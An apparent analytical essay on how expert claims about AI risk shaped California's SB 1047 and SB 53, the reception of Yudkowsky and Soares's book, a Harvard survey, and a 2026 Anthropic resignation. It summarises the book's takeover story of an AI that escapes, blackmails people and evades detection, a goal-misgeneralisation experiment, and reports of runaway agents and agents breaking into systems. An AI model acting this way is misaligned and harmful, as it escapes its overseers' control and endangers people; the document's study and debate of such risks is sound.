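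The next day Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig sent Newsom and the legislature's leaders a letter supporting the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and thought some catastrophic risks could emerge within years. Bengio also answered Li in Fortune on August 15, expressing "enormous respect" for her scientific work.

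Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, told Fortune (2024) that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but that this bill was not. Yann LeCun also opposed it, disagreeing with Bengio and Hinton as he had over the statement on extinction. CalChamber (2024), a publication of the California Chamber of Commerce, reported that researchers at several University of California campuses had signed a statement against the bill. Other academics signed the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, while admitting that they had "differing views about the bill and the risks it would address."

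Politicians on each side emphasized their experts' standing. Senator Wiener's office presented Hinton and Bengio as the two most cited AI researchers of all time. Pelosi (2024), in *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, described Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher." Such comparisons give Goldman's novice little help. These computer scientists were all qualified to judge what AI could do, but whether a law would drive startups out of California is a question for economists, and what "reasonable care" would mean in court is a question for lawyers. Lessig was the only lawyer among the five people who wrote that first op-ed and letter.

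Employees of leading AI companies wrote in a September statement that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Their statement had more relevant expertise behind it on this point, since some of the signers would have known from their own work whether such tests were practical.

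### Checking the claims against the text

Li's most damaging claim was that the shutdown rule would require a "kill switch" for every model above the threshold, and that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might delete. But the final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. Meta, for example, would not have needed a way to switch off a copy of its model that a student had downloaded.

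Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* called Li's claim false. The version of the bill she criticized probably already included the exception for copies outside the developer's control. She wrote before the legislature amended the bill in August, but Bengio (2024) described the exception in his reply nine days later, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, when he was still hoping for further amendments.

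Open-source developers had a better reason to worry than the one Li gave. A company that released a model would still have had to take reasonable care over copies that other people modified cheaply, including copies stripped of their safeguards. That is hard to do when anyone can download and alter the model, so a cautious company might have kept its best models private. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two members of Congress from California, made this argument after the August amendments. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported Wiener's answer that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks before release without unduly burdening open-source work.

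Other claims on both sides compare with the final text as follows:

| Claim | Who made it | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers would have to foresee every misuse | Li | The duty of care covered critical harms, not every misuse |
| The bill covers models that exceed a computing limit "or" cost $100 million | Li | A model had to exceed both limits |
| The bill doesn't address bias or deepfakes | Li | True, though Newsom signed several separate bills on deepfakes that September |
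| Developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse | Y Combinator, a startup investor | Civil lawsuits and penalties only |
| The bill applies only to models that cost over $100 million to train | Bengio and colleagues | Nearly true, but it also covered some fine-tuned models and companies that operate large computing clusters |
| Companies wouldn't need a license or advance permission | Bengio and colleagues | True |

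The supporters' claims hold up better, though Bengio's op-ed is inconsistent. He praised the bill for relying on companies to assess their own risks, then wrote in the next paragraph that we can't let corporations "grade their own homework." The yearly outside audits in the final text would have reduced that problem.

Predictions about the bill's economic effects are much harder to check. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, predicted in a letter quoted by MPR News (2024) that entrepreneurs and engineers would leave the state. Bengio and his cosigners thought it absurd to expect large companies to abandon the world's fifth-largest economy, especially since moving their headquarters wouldn't exempt them. Neither prediction was tested, because the bill was vetoed.

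### Who had a stake

Fortune's author note described Li as a computer scientist "widely credited with being the 'Godmother of AI,'" but didn't mention World Labs, the AI startup she had founded. In the Jacobin article *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that her company was backed by Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the campaign against the bill.

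Anderson counts conflicts of interest against a speaker's honesty, and Fortune's readers should have known about this one. How much Li stood to lose is less clear. Fortune later reported that World Labs had raised $230 million, and the bill would have covered the company only if it spent more than 40% of that on computing for a single model. Her tie to an investor that opposed the bill is a better reason for suspicion than any cost to her own company.

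The other participants had interests too. LeCun worked for Meta, which opposed the bill. Fortune disclosed under Bengio's article that Wiener's office had "facilitated" the piece, so Wiener had helped an independent expert endorse his own bill. When Nancy Pelosi came out against the bill, Fortune noted that Wiener was interested in her seat in Congress and might have to run against her daughter for it. These interests may explain why people chose a side, but they don't affect whether the shutdown rule covered downloaded copies.

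### From the op-ed to a new law

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, a milder bill by Wiener. Some links between Li's op-ed and that law are on record, while others are only guesses based on timing or similar wording.

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Op-ed to Pelosi's statement, August 16, 2024 | Documented | Pelosi refers readers to Li and links to the op-ed |
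| Op-ed to a letter from eight members of Congress, August 15 | Documented | Lovely reports that the letter cited Li prominently |
| Op-ed to the veto, September 29 | Inferred | Both object to the bill's threshold, but Newsom doesn't mention Li |
| Op-ed to Newsom's choice of Li as an adviser, the same day | Inferred | Timing only |
| Li and the other advisers to the June 2025 report | Documented | Li was one of three co-leads |
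| Report to SB 53, September 29, 2025 | Documented | The law cites the report and reuses its wording |

Even the documented links show only that politicians cited Li, and they may have made up their minds before they read her. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, sent Wiener a long list of objections on August 7, one day after the op-ed. She wrote that she had carefully reviewed the bill (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She and her colleague Anna Eshoo later attributed their view largely to the committee's staff of scientists and lawyers. They argued that AI safety was an unsolved technical problem, so the state lacked the evidence for such a restrictive law. Bengio and his cosigners saw much the same uncertainty as a reason for companies to take precautions before the risks became clearer.

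Newsom's reasons for the veto overlap only partly with Li's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power rather than their risks. Li had called the same threshold arbitrary, but she feared it might one day cover universities, while he feared it would miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill set strict standards for even the most basic uses of a large model. He didn't mention open source, which was central to her op-ed. He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

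Newsom's wording is closer to Lofgren's than to Li's. Her letter and his message both contain the phrase "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety." Officials use phrases like this, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, it is some evidence that her objections reached his office, and the message contains no evidence as strong that Li's op-ed did.

Lobbying is a rival explanation for the veto. OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and trade groups representing Google and Meta lobbied against the bill. Lovely wrote in The Guardian that investors had hired lobbyists with close ties to Newsom. Li may also have had more influence in private than in print. In *A victory for innovation and open source*, written after the veto, Ng thanked the people he thought had defeated the bill and credited Li and her Stanford institute with having "connected with politicians." He didn't say which politicians,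 or whether the op-ed had helped.

The governor knew Li before she wrote the op-ed, so her appointment on the day of the veto may not have been a reward for it. California Governor's Office (2024) quoted her in its account of an AI summit in May, about ten weeks before the op-ed. The office's announcement of her appointment, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), presented it as building on a partnership that dated from 2023. Her fellow advisers were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley.

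The three advisers led a group of scholars who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The group took no position on any bill. They recommended that the state protect whistleblowers, encourage outside evaluation, collect reports of harm and make companies disclose more about their models. They also wanted officials to consider predictions and simulations as well as harms that had already happened, and warned that some harms from powerful AI might be irreversible. On these points the report is closer to the letter from Bengio's group than to Li's op-ed. Bengio and Lessig both reviewed a draft, so people from both sides of the 2024 dispute contributed to it.

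AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that the legislature copied several of the report's principles almost word for word into the findings at the start of SB 53. Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, two months before the first draft of the report, so the report can't have been the original reason for it. He thanked the governor for convening the group and "working with us to refine the legislation."

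| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish (larger companies) |
| Ability to shut models down | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required |
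| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned, but larger companies must publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required, but larger companies must disclose how far outsiders were involved in assessing risks |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

Both bills protected whistleblowers and provided for CalCompute. Lofgren and Eshoo had said in 2024 that they would support those two parts, and had also praised the public reporting requirements. The new law keeps all three in some form but drops the ban on risky releases. It also requires less outside evaluation than the scholars had recommended.

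Newsom also accepted the same computing threshold in SB 53 that he had criticized in 2024. He could argue that an imprecise threshold does less damage when the duties are light, and Bommasani and colleagues had called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary." Still, his acceptance of the threshold suggests that it was less of an obstacle in 2024 than the bill's stricter duties and the companies' resistance to them.

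*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) includes a joint statement by Li, Cuéllar and Chayes welcoming the new law. Li had opposed another AI safety bill about 14 months earlier, but her op-ed had said that she was "not anti-AI governance," so her endorsement was not necessarily a change of mind.

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents companies report. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, but Congress has passed nothing comparable.

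### How op-eds change minds, and when that matters

Nobody measured how many people Li or Bengio persuaded. The best evidence on op-eds in general comes from Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby, who published *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* in 2018. They ran the same kind of randomized experiment on 3,567 members of the public, recruited online, and on 2,169 policy professionals, including journalists, academics and congressional staff.

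Some participants read one of five op-eds, and a control group read none. The op-eds had appeared in major news outlets and argued for libertarian policies, such as a flat income tax. Their writers were Senator Rand Paul and people linked to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank where Ekins works. The researchers asked everyone about the policies right away, and again after 10 and 30 days.

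Reading an op-ed moved people toward its position by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Among the public, between 65% and 70% of readers agreed with the writer immediately afterward, compared with about half of the control group. Roughly half of the effect had faded after ten days, but most of the rest remained after a month. The policy professionals also moved, but less than the public. Democrats and Republicans shifted by similar amounts. The researchers estimated that changing one person's mind with an op-ed costs between about 50 cents and $3.

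These effects are large for a single article, but the experiment differed from the fight in California in ways that probably made persuasion easier. The researchers gave participants the op-ed to read, whereas most Californians never opened Fortune. Participants also read only one side. Someone who read Li on August 6 and Bengio on August 15 might have ended up with roughly the same opinion they started with. And the researchers measured whether people agreed with a policy, not whether that agreement would affect their vote.

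Even an op-ed that persuades its readers may have no effect on a law. Suppose one costs $15,000 to write and place, reaches 100,000 Californians and persuades 15% of them. That is 15,000 people at a dollar each, but California has more than 20 million registered voters, so it is fewer than one in a thousand, and few of those persuaded will ever mention the subject to a legislator. Lovely considered SB 1047 popular with voters of both parties, and Newsom still vetoed it.

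Suppose the only reader who matters is an adviser to a governor undecided about a bill. If the op-ed lowers the chance that the governor will sign from 50% to 40%, it has cost $15,000 to change one mind slightly, but its effect on the law may be far larger than that suggests. Cost per mind changed is therefore a poor measure of political influence, because it counts the adviser and a reader in another state equally.

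The legislature still passed the bill about three weeks after Li's op-ed, by margins of roughly three to one, but opponents needed only a veto from Newsom. Overriding it would have taken a two-thirds vote in both houses, and the bill had received 48 votes in the Assembly, six short of the 54 needed. Li was also writing about a specific bill that would soon reach Newsom's desk, whereas Yudkowsky's op-ed in *TIME* asked for a worldwide treaty that the White House was not about to sign.

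An op-ed can also influence a decision without persuading the person who makes it. A Democratic governor who vetoes a safety bill under pressure from technology companies looks as if he is giving in to them. If a famous Stanford scientist has called the bill harmful and senior Democrats have repeated her warning, he looks as if he is following expert advice. Li's op-ed may have helped Newsom in this way even if he never read it, but nothing in his veto message shows that it did.

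## The book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Li's op-ed could influence a law by reaching one governor, but a worldwide halt to AI development would need the support of many governments, and probably of many voters. Yudkowsky had called for such a halt in *TIME* without defending most of his premises. On September 16, 2025, he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which defends those premises for readers outside the field.

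### From research to persuasion

MIRI had long concentrated on research, but its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced a new top priority, "broad public communication and policy change." MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop.

That May, Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, wrote that she wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. She expected the usual bargaining to weaken any law unless legislators understood that superintelligence would kill them and their children. MIRI would try to reach policymakers and some of their advisers, and also the general public, because elected officials want to please their constituents. Duleba didn't expect to convince a large majority of recognized AI experts and didn't think MIRI had to. Anderson advises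 lay people to wait until the experts agree, so MIRI was asking the public to act on a warning that fails Anderson's last test.

Several people had urged Duleba to be more diplomatic. She replied that many other organizations already were, and that their staff often agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a watered-down version of their views. She also thought audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that only the full message would move anyone to take such drastic steps.

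Her list of projects included "a short, powerful book for general audiences" and an online reference for the details the book would have to omit. According to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, the team had two people at the start of 2024. Its biggest problem was explaining technical and upsetting ideas to people with less background than MIRI's usual readers. Senior staff knew how clever insiders misread the argument, and the new writers had experience teaching hard subjects to more ordinary audiences. Each group often doubted the other's approach.

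### A blunt title and famous names

With a title like this, the book is easy to dismiss as the work of cranks. One commenter on MIRI's LessWrong post *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) thought praise from "well-known non-cranks" was one of the quickest ways to prevent this. The post reported that more people were willing to endorse the book publicly than MIRI had expected.

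The book's website, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, quotes scientists, former officials, writers, actors and a pop musician. They endorsed different things:

| Endorser | Background | What the endorsement says about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Bernanke | Economist, former chairman of the Federal Reserve | Recommends the book's account of the risks, without saying how likely they are |
| Jon Wolfsthal | Former White House national security official | Finds the case that it would almost certainly happen "compelling" |
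| Suzanne Spaulding | Former Homeland Security official | Readers needn't agree with the prediction |
| Jack Shanahan | Retired general, first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center | Skeptical that AI is on course to cause it |
| Stephen Fry | Actor and writer | We are sleepwalking into disaster |
| Mark Ruffalo | Actor | Unchecked superhuman AI is an existential threat |

Shanahan had run a military AI program, so his background is the most relevant of the six, and he is the one who says he doubts the thesis. The endorsements are good evidence that serious people found the book worth reading, but weak evidence that its title is true, especially since publishers don't print replies from people who disliked a book.

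The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained on his blog that Yudkowsky and Soares also asked supporters to order early, to help the book reach the bestseller lists and public debate (Aaronson, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). The book appeared on the *New York Times* bestseller list of October 5, according to its entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, and *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* chose it as one of the best books of the year, according to the publisher's description on Apple Books. A bestseller list doesn't show how many buyers were already fans. A better sign that the book reached other readers is a review in the journal *Family Medicine* by a physician, Huntington (2026), who found its tone "not shrill."

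### The argument

*IABIED Book Review*, a long assessment on LessWrong, divides the book's case into four claims. With the policy that Yudkowsky and Soares draw from them, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is powerful. Humans transformed the world because they reason better than other animals, and a machine that far surpassed humans could transform it again.
2. AI companies will probably build such a machine if nobody stops them.
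3. Nobody knows how to give it the goals its makers intend, and current methods would almost certainly give it different ones.
4. A superintelligence with different goals would kill everyone, because it would have other uses for the resources that keep people alive.
5. Governments should therefore stop everyone from building one until people understand AI far better.

The third premise gets the most resistance from well-informed critics. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI is "grown, not crafted." Engineers don't write a model's goals into it. They run a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model scores well in training, and then see what they get. Evolution produced humans in a similar way. It favored ancestors who passed on their genes, but people came to want things that were correlated with doing so, such as sweet food and sex, and then invented calorie-free sweeteners and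 contraception. Someone who knew only what evolution rewarded would have had trouble predicting either invention.

*IABIED Book Review* describes an experiment that the book seems to leave out. Researchers rewarded an AI for reaching a coin in a video game, and always put the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end. Running to the end had earned the same reward as reaching the coin, so the training did not favor one goal over the other. Varying the coin's position during training is the obvious remedy, but developers have to know which details to vary.

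Yudkowsky and Soares can't predict what a superintelligence would want, but they are almost sure it would be bad for us. The review compares this to a lottery, where you can be confident of losing without knowing the winning number. The comparison works if goals that let humanity survive are rare and developers can't train an AI to have them. The dispute is over the second condition.

For the fourth premise, the book tells a three-chapter story, presented as one way events could go, about an AI called Sable that escapes and then overcomes humanity. Its proposed remedy is close to the op-ed's but adds a ban on research that makes AI more capable.

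### Objections to the argument

Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023, reviewed the book for *The Times Literary Supplement*. He summed up his advice as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss" (Marcus, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*). The blogger Zvi quotes much of the review in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Marcus agrees that nobody has solved alignment, that superintelligence might come relatively soon and that governments should worry more. But he doubts that a smarter AI would inevitably try to eliminate us, because existing systems have shown no malice. He also doubts that it would inevitably win.

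Zvi Mowshowitz answers that Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to be indifferent to humans, not malicious. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't settle whether an AI trained on human writing would be indifferent.

Marcus also thinks the Sable story is very unlikely because it depends on a long chain of unlikely steps, such as the AI making a biological weapon, blackmailing people successfully and avoiding detection. Zvi replies that Sable pursues many plans at once and expects some to fail. A plan with five steps that each work half the time would succeed about 3% of the time, but an AI that tried 20 such plans would have a 47% chance of succeeding at least once. That assumes failures don't alert anyone. Marcus expects people to fight back after the first failed attempt, so the two mainly disagree about how much warning people would get and how well they would use it.

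William MacAskill, the philosopher who criticized functional decision theory, disputes the book's comparison between AI training and evolution. He argues that developers try to make AI that behaves well in new situations, whereas evolution had no goal of producing people who would still maximize their offspring in a world with contraception. Developers can also test a model in a wide range of settings, correct it in detail, partly inspect its internals, and train against any desire for power. Defenders of the book reply that the comparison is only the first step in its argument. They say some flaws may appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals, designed a successor, or had a real chance to take over, and developers can't convincingly simulate such a chance.

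MIRI considers present alignment work insufficient, though not irrelevant. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so sure it is insufficient, given that researchers may soon have help from AI about as capable as themselves. OpenAI's runaway agents in 2026 showed that a leading company can fail to anticipate dangerous behavior. They also gave researchers a failure to study that killed nobody, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect that kind of feedback to be enough.

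Clara Collier, in her *Asterisk* review *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier work but "significantly less coherent". She thinks they have failed to update their views as the field changed, and that their case still depends on an AI that improves itself explosively. Max Harms of MIRI replied that it doesn't, and Zvi points out that Sable, the AI in the book's scenario, never makes such a leap. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book offers parables instead of testable claims. They work at Mechanize, a company whose critics say it is helping to destroy the world, so they have a stake too. But Christiano had a similar problem when he tried to find a bet with Yudkowsky that would resolve before the world ended.

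### How sure does the book need to be?

Several reviewers accept much of the book's argument but not the claim in its title. Zvi, in his *Book Review*, would add "probably" before "dies." Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, called the first two parts the best explanation of the danger for a general audience in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. But the book didn't persuade him of its thesis, and he would tell people to skip the last part.

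MacAskill puts the risk at roughly 1% to 10%. He said so in the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post in which MIRI's Rob Bensinger had accused him of more or less wanting governments to sit back. Shlegeris called this a ridiculous straw man, and Bensinger admitted that he had been overconfident about MacAskill's views. Bensinger also wrote that the exact probability matters much less to MIRI than whether people see the situation as crazy and want governments involved. Shlegeris answered that the authors had chosen to build their book around the stronger claim, so reviewers were right to judge that claim.

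The probability does matter for the policy. In the earlier example, a short pause was worthwhile if the risk was above 8%. If a ban lasting decades had a downside of 20 units instead of 2 and removed four fifths of the risk, it would be worthwhile only if the risk was above 25%. Someone who accepts MacAskill's estimate should then reject the ban and look for measures with smaller downsides, while someone who puts the risk at 50% should accept the ban.

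Campaigners also disagree about whether to ask for the ban. Scott Alexander observes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that MIRI and its more moderate allies each say what they believe, and each happens to think its own message is better public relations. Suppose a modest law has a 50% chance of passing and would cut the risk by 2 percentage points, while a treaty has a 2% chance and would cut it by 60. Working for the law would then reduce the risk by 1 point on average, and working for the treaty by 1.2. If the law would cut the risk by 3 points instead, it would be the better choice. Nobody knows these numbers well enough to rule out either strategy.

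The two campaigns can also interfere with each other. MacAskill describes a conversation with someone who took the risk seriously and could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety. This person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, considered that a dumb idea, and was annoyed to keep hearing it. MacAskill guesses that Yudkowsky's op-ed in *TIME* was a big factor. One anecdote can't establish how common this reaction is, but counting the op-ed's invitations and mentions would miss this possible harm.

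### Objections to the authors

In *The New York Times*, Stephen Marche wrote that the book "reads like a Scientology manual" and compared its digressions to being locked in a room with the most annoying students from college, as quoted by the blogger Simanaitis (2025). The New Statesman called Yudkowsky the lead "AI Doomer." These remarks are about style and personality, and they don't show whether any of the five steps is wrong.

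Émile Torres raises Yudkowsky's record of predictions in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. According to Torres, Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that computers would surpass humanity in 2021, and later moved the date to 2025. A bad record is a reason to trust his confidence less, as Garfinkel argued, but it can't refute his arguments. Shariatmadari (2025), in *The Guardian*'s *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls Yudkowsky's failed prediction about nanotechnology but notes that a serial doom-monger can "still be right."

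Torres also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding a transhumanist agenda, a wish to transform humanity through technology. MIRI hadn't kept this secret. Duleba's strategy says that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic" and that humanity should build them once it knows how to do so safely. This goal matters to readers who want AI stopped for good, because they don't share it, but it has no bearing on whether building such systems now would kill everyone.

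The writer Cory Doctorow calls hype and doom two sides of the same sales pitch, according to ICWA's *Who serves whom?*, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful. The philosopher Huw Price had already answered part of this in his endorsement of the book, noting that Yudkowsky and Soares don't come from the AI industry and were writing about the danger before the industry existed in its present form. They are therefore unlikely to have a commercial motive beyond selling the book. Doctorow could still be right that their warning helps companies attract investors.

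One objection to the authors also applies partly to their argument. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* complains that they often admit to stepping outside their expertise but still make huge, confident recommendations. It doubts, for instance, that China would accept an American attack on North Korea over AI research. Ballantyne calls such overreach trespassing, and it weakens the fifth step of the argument more than the first four. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, set the authors' personalities aside and wrote that the only question that matters is whether they are correct.

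### The Harvard event

Most of the reviewers either knew the debate well or reviewed books for a living. The best evidence of how the argument affects other people comes from a talk Soares gave at Harvard on March 11, 2026. He and Greg Kestin, the Harvard physics teacher who moderated, surveyed the audience before and after the talk and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

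Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Of roughly 180 people present, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and the researchers could match both survey responses for 89 people.

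For the main question, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The rise in the median looks larger because the median moved a whole range at once. The share of people who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%, a net change of about seven people.

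Altogether 29 people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed where they were. The results differed by how much people said they had known about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

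The one remaining person had heard nothing about it before. The share of people who were very or completely confident in their answers rose from 17% to 28%. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement rose from 93% to 96%. This was an unusually receptive audience, since 70% of American voters agreed with the statement in a 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

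Chance is a poor explanation for the newcomers' movement. Nine of the 15 changed their answers, all upward. If up and down had been equally likely, all nine would move up only once in 512 tries, so the researchers report a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1. But they compare chance with the hypothesis that fits the data best, which they could choose only after seeing the data. If every probability of moving up, from 0 to 100%, had seemed equally plausible beforehand, the ratio would be about 51 to 1, which is still strong evidence against chance.

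It is harder to say what moved them, because the study had no control group and can't separate the effect of the argument from that of the speaker's manner, the mood of the room or the sense that Soares hoped for higher numbers. The survey was anonymous, which reduces the last problem but doesn't remove it. Soares cowrote the book, gave the talk and helped write the study. He and Kestin list most of the study's weaknesses themselves, but an outside team would have had less reason to hope for a particular result. The audience chose to attend an event with an alarming title, and about half of them are missing from the matched results. Nobody surveyed them again later, so the study can't show whether the change lasted. In the op-ed experiments by Coppock and his colleagues, about half of the effect faded within ten days.

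The 70% is also conditional on companies proceeding unimpeded, so someone could choose that range and still expect governments to step in. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% in answer to a question without that assumption. The difference between 5% and 70% therefore comes partly from the question and partly from who answered it.

The difference between newcomers and experts is the study's most interesting result and its least certain. Only two of the ten experts changed their views. If each was as likely to go up as down, both would go down one time in four. Participants also classified themselves as newcomers or experts after the talk. A newcomer impressed by Soares may have decided that they had known only a little before, which would produce some of the pattern by itself.

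If the pattern is real, it could mean that experts know counterarguments that newcomers haven't heard, and Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have seen more in the point about language models. Or the experts may only have heard the arguments before. Someone who has already taken an argument into account shouldn't change their estimate on hearing it again, however good it is. The experts also didn't start out less worried than the others, since familiarity had no significant correlation with people's first answers. In Field's survey, the AI experts who knew the least about safety research were the least concerned, so knowing more doesn't reliably make people calmer.

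A second event could help tell these explanations apart. Organizers could randomly assign newcomers to hear either Soares or an equally skilled critic, such as Marcus, and then the other speaker a week later. They could survey the newcomers after each talk and again a month later. If newcomers simply moved toward whoever had spoken last, the Harvard result would be weak evidence for the book's argument. If they stayed more worried than before after hearing both speakers, there would be much better evidence that the argument survives criticism.

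## Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 and the polls around it

On September 8, 2026, six months after Soares's talk at Harvard, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives." Within days he was on national television, and within a month he was testifying before the New York City Council. His warning was similar to Soares's, but it reached millions of people who hadn't gone looking for one, while Soares's audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction.

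### The thread and the replies

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In seven posts, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade," and that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. He thought the remedy might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. By his account, their researchers saw the hazards but kept going because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

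Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ..."

Other researchers backed Coxon. Two of Hubinger's colleagues, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate." Paul Christiano, who had been less pessimistic than Yudkowsky in their 2021 exchange, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable." On September 13, the day after he published his first essay on slowing down, Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more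 than he disagreed.

By then Coxon's first post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026). Jan Leike made a similar complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, and his post reached 6 million. paddo thinks the replies made the difference, because nobody senior at either company said Coxon was wrong. That is plausible, since Hubinger's reply alone had about 37 million views within two days. But the public had also just heard about AI agents breaking into computer systems, which hadn't happened when Leike resigned. The number of people who read Coxon's post is also lower than the view count, because one person can view a post several times.

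### What an insider can know

Gary Marcus thinks the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030 is absurd, but he took Coxon seriously as a witness. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that someone who has spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic can testify to how people there think. He sees less reason to believe that such people understand how the world works outside their technical field. The distinction applies to Coxon's later testimony in New York as well as to his thread:

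| What Coxon said | How he could know | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI think it could kill everyone | Colleagues told him | Survey the staff anonymously |
| Leaders sound calmer in public than in private | He heard them in private | Question them under oath |
| AI writes most of the code, and staff no longer check it very carefully | He worked there | Inspect the companies' code reviews |
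| Humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI | His own judgment | Partly, through experiments on weaker systems |
| That could end in human extinction | His own judgment, outside his field | No direct test |

Even in the first row, Coxon can't say how common the belief is. "The people building AI" sounds like nearly all of them, but Marcus presumes the belief is common but not universal. Frightened people are more likely to confide in a colleague who shares their fear. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, and Coxon may have made the same mistake.

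A single resignation is also weak evidence of danger. OpenAI and Anthropic have about 16,000 employees between them, so somebody would probably quit over fear of extinction eventually, even if the risk were tiny. Hubinger's reply is harder to dismiss this way, because his admission that Anthropic has no plan concerns work he is responsible for and knows better than most people. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public and can't have welcomed the admission. His figure of 10% is much weaker evidence, because it depends on what an uncontrolled AI would do and whether people could survive it, and leading an alignment team doesn't make him an expert on either.

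In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that reporters gave both men too much credit by assuming that the people making the technology must know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle." Ball is right that building a model doesn't qualify anyone to predict the end of humanity. But he also argues that the AI industry itself imposed the story of extinction, even though his own examples include Nick Bostrom's 2014 book and the one by Yudkowsky and Soares, which both came from outside the industry.

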